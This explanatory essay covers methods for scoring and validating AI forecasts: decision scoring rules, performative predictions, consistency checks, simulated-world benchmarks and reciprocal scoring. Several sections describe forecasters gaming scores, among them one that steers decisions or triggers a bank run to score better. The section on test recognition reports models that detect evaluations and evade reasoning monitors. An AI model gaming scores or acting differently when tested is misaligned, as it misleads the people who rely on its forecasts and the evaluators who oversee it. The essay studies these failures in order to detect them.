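*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets out the usual model. The decision maker first announces a rule for turning forecasts into an action. The forecaster then gives the probability of every outcome under every action. The decision maker takes an action and scores the forecaster on that action's outcome alone.

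Suppose the company always launches where the forecast is higher and scores forecasts with the Brier score. An honest forecaster says 50% for Spain, so the company launches there and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A dishonest forecaster says 5% for Spain and 10% for Sweden. The company then launches in Sweden, where the forecast is correct, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is much better. Nobody finds out that the forecast for Spain was false, and the company's chance of a profit has fallen from 50% to 10%.

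If a developer keeps the versions of an AI system that score best, and users act on the forecasts, the developer will tend to keep versions that steer people towards predictable failures, even if the system has no motive to do so.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives a similar example with the log score and describes the general result, which Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can ensure that a forecaster does strictly best by being honest about the chosen action.

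Chen, Kash and colleagues found a way around this. As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises their work, strictly proper scoring requires the decision maker to choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. The decision maker then divides the score by the chance of the action taken. If that chance is d, the forecast for the action contributes, on average:

d × (score / d) = score

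Dividing each forecast's score by the probability that its action is taken makes the forecast count as much, on average, as if the decision maker had tried every action. The score for an action taken 1% of the time must therefore be multiplied by 100, to make up for the 99% of the time when its forecast goes unscored.

In the example, the company could choose the better-looking country 99% of the time and the other country 1% of the time. An honest forecaster would then expect a total score of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The dishonest one would expect a worse score, 0.54, because the false 5% forecast for Spain now counts in full.

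Weighting makes the score noisier, because the score for the rarely chosen country is usually zero and occasionally very large. With an honest forecast of 10% for Sweden, the weighted score has a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary Brier score. A tester would need over a hundred times as many decisions to measure it as precisely.

For a decision taken once, there is a 99% chance that the forecast for Sweden will never be scored. The company must also be willing to go to Sweden if the draw selects it, and the forecaster has to believe it will. A company might accept that for a minor product, but no government would accept a 1% chance of not evacuating a city it believes is about to flood. Randomising is more practical for small, repeated decisions, where it can build a record, though users then have to extrapolate from that record to large decisions.

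### Rewarding good decisions

In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed decision scoring rules, which reward the forecaster according to how well the chosen action turns out instead of testing every branch. The simplest rule gives the forecaster a fixed share of the benefit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains that this rule is proper but not strictly proper. The forecaster does best by steering the company to Spain, but gets the same reward whether it says 90% or 50%.

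For a yes-or-no outcome, the curves used earlier to build proper scores can fix that. Take a curve G that not only bends upwards but also rises, and pay the forecaster:

G(p) + (u − p) × G′(p)

Here p is the forecast for the chosen action, and u is 1 if the company makes a profit and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of profit is q, reporting q gives the highest expected payment, G(q). Because G increases, that payment is highest when the company takes the action with the highest true chance. With G(p) = p², the expected payment is 0.25 for an honest forecaster, whose forecasts lead the company to Spain, and 0.01 for one who steers it to Sweden.

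Such a rule can give the decision maker the best action and an honest probability for it without randomising, but it can't test the forecast for Sweden. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* proves that, when the decision maker always takes the best-looking action, forecasts for the other actions can affect a proper score only by changing which action is taken, so the forecaster could say 1% or 40% for Sweden and get the same score.

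The payments are also a poor measure of skill. A forecaster advising a company that has only bad options will be paid little, however good the advice. The method fails if the forecaster has a separate interest in the decision. For example, a consultant might get work only if the company chooses Sweden. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for that case, but the decision maker has to know what the interest is worth to the forecaster.

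*Joint Scoring Rules* instead uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with the difference between their scores. The decision maker goes by the most favourable forecast that anyone gives for each action. If one forecaster says 5% for Spain and the other says 50%, the company goes to Spain and the first forecaster loses. Steering the company to Sweden wouldn't help either of them, because the easy question would improve both scores equally. The paper proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. In practice, two copies of one language model may both be wrong about Spain, and then neither would expose the other's mistake.

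*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) calls the methods for a single forecaster partial workarounds, which is a fair description.

### How well AI answers conditional questions

The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence about their accuracy. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems were better than an average smart person, but thought top superforecasters were still more accurate. The institute is working on a benchmark and expects better measurements within months. Until then, a system's good record on ordinary questions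 is weak evidence that it can accurately forecast the results of a decision.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Alexander's example is whether the economy will do worse if the Democrats win an election. Suppose the winner has no effect on the economy, which is currently as likely to be bad as good. A bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. Voters blame the Republican president for a bad economy, so the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if the economy is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. The chance of a bad economy next year is then 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose.

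A forecaster who gives those two numbers will be perfectly calibrated and have the best expected score on either branch. But the true effect of voting for the Democrats is zero, so a reader who takes the 20-point gap as that effect will be wrong.

One remedy is to add conditions to the forecasts. In this example, the gap disappears once they take the current economy into account. Alexander suggests that an AI could do this for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables, which would be absurd to ask of a person. At least one company already tries something similar, though he knows of no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a variable that matters.

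Another remedy is to ask the AI for the causal effect directly. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a betting market can't do this, because it needs an observable outcome to pay the winners. But a tester also needs an observable outcome, so the AI's answer can't be scored in the usual way. Making the choice at random would solve both this problem and that of the missing branch, because a coin toss doesn't depend on the economy. Researchers can't ask voters to elect a party by coin toss, so some are turning to simulated games.

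### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the chance of the event itself, as well as the choice of action. Suppose a well-known AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and the higher the number, the more depositors withdraw their money because of it. A forecast of 30% could then make the chance of a run 30%, while a forecast of 98% could cause enough panic to make it 98%.

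Both forecasts are accurate once published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point. The expected Brier score of an accurate forecast p is p(1 − p), which gives:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

0.98 × 0.02 = 0.02

A lower Brier score is better, so the system does better by announcing the run. If it did this at bank after bank, a tester who saw only the log would find excellent calibration and high forecasts that nearly always came true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more generally that strictly proper scores can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids the problem within a model that includes audits.

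The forecast with the best expected score may not even be accurate. At a second bank, the chance of a run is 20% plus half of the published probability. The only accurate forecast is 40%, with an expected score of 0.24. If the forecaster says 0% instead, the chance falls to 20% and the expected score improves to 0.20. By lying, the forecaster calms depositors but also misleads the regulator into thinking that a bank with a 20% chance of a run has no risk of one.

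Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the event, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs, and they give limits on the gap. They also show that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is bounded, the tester can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as close as they like to a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches the forecaster's beliefs after it has been made.

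The general formula for proper scores helps to explain why. Let f(p) be the chance of the event after a forecast of p. The expected reward is G(p) + (f(p) − p) × G′(p). Setting its slope to zero gives the error of the best report:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The first factor on the right is the strength of the forecast's influence, which the tester can't change. But the tester can choose a curve for which the ratio G′/G″ is small. For G(p) = e^(−10p), the ratio is −0.1. The best report at the second bank is then 30%, and the chance of a run is 35%, so the error shrinks from 20 points to 5. Replacing the 10 with 100 would reduce the error to half a point, but the rewards for realistic forecasts would be almost zero.

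An accurate forecast of p scores G(p) on average, so the curve also determines which fixed point the forecaster prefers. The curve e^(−10p) falls as p rises, so at the first bank the forecaster prefers 30% to 98%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster prefers 98%. When forecasts affect their own outcomes, the choice of score therefore encourages some outcomes over others, even if nobody intends it.

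This solution doesn't extend to questions with more than two outcomes, such as which of three banks will fail first. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for such questions can guarantee that the report with the highest expected score is close to a fixed point, even if the forecast's influence is bounded.

They also consider forecasters that treat the chance of the event as unaffected by their forecasts. Such a forecaster has no reason to influence the outcome, and it will settle only on fixed points. Training an AI system this way would remove the incentive to start a bank run to improve its score. But both 30% and 98% are fixed points at the first bank, so the system could still settle on 98%.

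Hiding the forecast removes its influence, as in the hospitals' silent trials, but a regulator can't act on a hidden forecast. Showing it only to the regulator prevents panic among depositors, though the regulator's response may still change the outcome. If the regulator rescues a bank after a 60% forecast of failure, the log will record a No but won't show whether the forecast was wrong or the rescue worked.

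### Systems that recognise a test

A record is useful only if the system forecasts the same way in tests and in real use. Language models have become better at telling the two apart. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. It also reported that, in some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

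Those findings come from safety tests, and a model can recognise a test without changing its probabilities. But forecasting tests are easy to recognise, because their questions have exact deadlines and resolution rules and often come by the hundred. A manager asking for advice is more likely to describe a messy situation, mention the answer they hope for and say what they will do next. A model that tends to please its users might be well calibrated on test questions and too optimistic when advising a manager, without any intention to deceive. The version customers use may also run fewer searches than the version tested in the tournament.

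A tester can look for such differences by asking the same questions in both forms. For example, the tester could ask each of 200 questions twice in the tournament's format to measure how much the answers vary by chance, then ask it again as part of a realistic client request. If the answers change much more between formats than between repeats, the tournament score doesn't describe what clients get. If they don't, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may have recognised the imitation client request as a test too. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

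Scoring forecasts from ordinary use is better, because the system has no test to recognise. Clients would have to agree to log their questions, and many would need clearer wording before anyone could resolve them. The log would still be mostly routine business. If a system behaved differently only when asked about a war or a treaty, thousands of accurate sales forecasts would not reveal it. A record is evidence only about cases that the system treats alike. The score cannot show whether a decision taken only once is such a case, so the user has to judge that from other evidence.

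## Testing forecasts whose outcomes will not arrive in time

A government negotiating a treaty today can't wait until 2040 to learn whether an AI system's forecast about it was accurate. It can still get some evidence by checking whether the system's forecasts contradict one another, testing the system in a simulated world, comparing its answers with those of other skilled forecasters, and scoring its forecasts of earlier steps towards the outcome. A system can do well on any of these tests and still be wrong about the outcome in 2040.

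### Consistency checks

A consistency check asks a system related questions separately and looks for contradictions. For example, a system might give a 60% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by 2040 and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that they won't. If the system treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if they sign and $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if they don't. A trader who sells it both bets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, for a profit of $0.10. At least one of the forecasts must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

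Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score based on ten checks. One is that if an event implies another, it can't be the more likely of the two, so a treaty by 2035 can't be more likely than a treaty by 2040. Another applies to conditional forecasts:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

For each set of answers, they calculate the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that starts from the system's forecasts and adjusts its prices as the trader bets. If the system gives p to an event and r to its opposite, the profit is:

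−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

If the forecasts for an event and its opposite are 60% and 50%, the profit is 0.01, which they use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is 0.057, because 89% for the event implies 11% for its opposite, and 1% is a very different forecast from 11%.

The researchers tested eight language models, most of them on 5,000 sets of questions. The events had happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the size of the violations on the conditional check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, so models that contradicted themselves more tended to forecast worse. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The check on opposites was a much poorer predictor of accuracy,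 with correlations of 0.60 on the Metaculus and Manifold questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

All ten checks together had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. The models' error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the result may reflect that more capable models do better at both tasks. The 0.92 is also probably too high, because it is the best of ten results from a small group of models.

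Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on certain checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. A forecaster that treats every event as a separate coin toss, giving 50% to each event and 25% to any two both happening, can pass all ten checks without using any information about the events. To see whether consistency is informative over longer periods, the researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028.

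A newer check is to ask a model the same question twice. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, had 24 models forecast events in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They then told each model that the game had continued but there was no news, and asked again. The forecasts changed by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 18.7 points when the researchers revealed a real development. More capable models changed their forecasts less when there was no news, and GPT-5.5 gave exactly the same forecast 96% of the time. But on 750 other questions about the same games, every model did worse than a forecast of the base rate.

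### Simulated worlds

ForecastBench-Sim, released in November 2026, can measure a forecast's error against an event's true probability because it uses a game, which, unlike the real world, can run more than once. It runs a simulated world up to a certain point and saves it. The model reads a written report on the world's state and history, then forecasts what will happen. The simulator continues from the saved point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 100 of those replays, its true probability is about 10%, and a forecast of 30% has a squared error of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04. The luck of a single outcome doesn't affect the score, and nobody can have leaked the future of a newly generated world.

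Rare events are also easy to study this way. Lee and colleagues ran 15 cities without a mayor in Micropolis, the open-source version of the original *SimCity*, and asked 24 models to forecast disasters and other changes. On 940 questions whose true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, the average true probability was 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated the risk on average, with mean forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. Sixteen still did better than a base rate taken from the other cities.

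The size of that error depends on how many questions the tester puts in each prompt. In a smaller test with eight models, forecasts for rare events were 15 points too high on average when each prompt contained one question, and 7 points too high when it contained 50. Someone who asks about a single disaster may therefore get a worse forecast than the main results suggest.

In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues tested conditional forecasts by revealing one fact about the next 30 turns, such as a civilization losing three cities. The correct answer is how often the event happens in replays where that fact holds. When the fact changed the correct answer by more than 5 points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, revealing the fact did not make their forecasts more accurate.

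A lost city may be a sign that a civilization was already weak, so these questions don't measure causal effects. To measure one, a tester can load the saved game, change one thing and replay it. Suppose a civilization is at war by turn 120 in 300 of 1,000 ordinary replays, and in 450 of 1,000 replays that start with a different form of government. The change has raised the chance of war by 15 percentage points. The tester can score forecasts for both branches, whereas a real decision reveals the outcome of only one.

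The Forecasting Research Institute first tried this in a June 2026 paper by Lee, Merrill and Karger, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They switched a civilization's government to a republic in one test and added 500 gold to its treasury in another. They ran each altered game only once and described the results as a demonstration.

The November study simulated each condition 1,000 times in Starsim, a disease simulator. Models read about an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine on day 21. Of 23 models, 22 did better than they would have by repeating their own forecasts for the same epidemic without a vaccine, which shows that they made some use of the information about the vaccine. However, the scores don't separate errors about the vaccine's effect from errors about the epidemic itself.

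Forecasting the world is harder than forecasting a game, but Alexander points out that results from a game can still provide preliminary evidence about real-world forecasting if the differences in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts are similar in both. There is no direct evidence yet that these differences are similar.

The models' skill must also come from something other than familiarity with the game, because knowing how *SimCity* calculates traffic won't help a model make forecasts about a treaty. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 true-or-false statements about Micropolis. Among models of similar general ability, those that knew more about the program tended to make better forecasts on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%.

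The report given to the models also has to contain enough information. The Freeciv replays start from the complete saved game, but the report leaves out the map and what each civilization is researching, so even an ideal forecaster couldn't always match the true probabilities. Poor forecasts in Starsim are harder to attribute to missing information, because standard epidemic equations, using only numbers in the report, forecast infections without a vaccine better than 17 of the 24 models did.

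Comparisons with other leaderboards give mixed evidence on whether the benchmark measures real forecasting skill. Its overall scores correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's model leaderboard across 18 shared models, but at 0.37 with ForecastBench across 17. Neither correlation was statistically significant after adjustment for the models' general ability.

There is better evidence that a simulator can reveal specific errors that also occur in real data. When models forecast a quantity in Freeciv 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded their 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, when it should have done so at most 25% of the time. For 20-week forecasts of measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962, the figure was 82.3%. However, the researchers found this pattern while searching the data for errors, and they chose measles forecast dates before each outbreak's peak, when cases were still rising.

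*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts in Freeciv when a quantity had been growing faster and faster and could suddenly collapse, because their highest estimates followed the growth too far. The same pattern appeared in data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. Both this finding and the 75th-percentile finding can be true, because this one concerns how much the overestimates worsen forecasts when growth stops, and the other concerns how often results exceed the forecast. The more capable models had done better on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds.

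### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions have no simulator and will not resolve in anyone's lifetime. For these, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups and scoring each person on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and accurate has no better strategy than working out the most accurate answer.

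The method can also reward people for doing no work. For example, if everyone answers zero when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they all get a perfect score. Karger and colleagues show that careful answers are the only stable result if the prize is large enough, everybody knows that at least one participant always works carefully, and careful work leads everyone to the same answer. The last assumption is strong for a question about the next hundred years.

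In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. Each person answered ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June, less than four weeks away. The researchers randomly offered one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for predicting a superforecaster panel's answers, and a third prizes drawn by lottery. The median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Rewarding people for predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both worked better than the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the panel-prediction group.

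This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people, but the questions were short-term, and the panel was likely to be accurate on them. A second study tried the method on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how much each of 13 policies would reduce US deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

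The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which the researchers could later compare with the official count. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021, so the teams' shared view of the pandemic was much too optimistic. Their policy ranking may still have been right, but their agreement doesn't prove it. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

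Shared error is a bigger danger when the forecasters are similar AI models. Karger and colleagues worry that a forecaster who finds an obscure but important article will ignore it, expecting the other group to miss it. They propose using large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if 50 copies of one model run the same searches, they all find it or all miss it, so the chance that all of them miss it is 90%.

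Using models from different companies helps only if their errors differ. All 24 models in Micropolis, from several companies, overestimated rare events. If such a group's median for a disaster were 15% and the true chance were 1.5%, a model that reported 15% would get a perfect reciprocal score, and one that reported 1.5% would score worse. A tester should include people in the comparison group and check the group's median against a base rate where one exists.

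Reciprocal scoring can still help find good forecasters sooner. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests that comparing people's forecasts with those of other forecasters could identify the skilled ones before enough questions have resolved to score them. The tester can then check the selection when the questions resolve.

### Early indicators

A tester can also break a long-range forecast into steps that resolve sooner. Suppose a system gives a 5% chance that the United States and China will have a treaty limiting AI development in force by the end of 2040. Before any of the steps resolve, the tester logs the system's forecast for each step and what its treaty forecast would become after a Yes or a No:

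| Early indicator | Chance of Yes | Treaty forecast if Yes | Treaty forecast if No | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two leaders mention AI in a joint statement by the end of 2027 | 60% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 0.5 points |
| Formal treaty talks begin by the end of 2029 | 20% | 17% | 2% | 4.8 points |
| The two governments agree on how to inspect data centres by the end of 2032 | 10% | 32% | 2% | 5.4 points |

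Each row has to average to the current forecast. For the talks, 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. If the average were 8%, the forecast would be expected to rise, so the system should raise it now. This is one of the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues use.

The last column shows how far each indicator would move the treaty forecast on average, and so which indicators are worth following. The joint statement will resolve first, but the forecast would hardly change whichever way it resolves, so the talks are a much better indicator. If they begin in 2028, the system's forecast for them scores 0.64, and its treaty forecast should rise to 17%. Without the logged rule, the system's owner could dismiss the talks as a formality and keep the treaty forecast at 5%.

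Scoring the 20% forecast doesn't test the 17% forecast, because a system might predict very well when talks will begin but poorly how often they lead to a treaty. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the early questions also didn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

Early indicators may also fail to settle a large disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. Even an answer that halved the higher forecast and doubled the lower one would leave the higher forecast about forty times the lower one.

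In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring to judge which early questions are informative. This would give forecasters a reason to think carefully about how those questions relate to the final outcome, but groups of forecasters could still share a mistaken view of that relationship.

A tester with a question about 2040 can combine all four methods, because each can expose problems that the others miss:

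| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Forecasts that can't all be right | Forecasts that fit together but are wrong |
| Simulated worlds | Errors in probabilities and causal effects, including for rare events | Errors that occur only outside the simulator |
| Reciprocal scoring | How well a forecaster predicts the judgment of other skilled forecasters | Errors that the forecasters share |
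| Early indicators | Accuracy on steps towards the outcome | Mistakes about how those steps affect the outcome |
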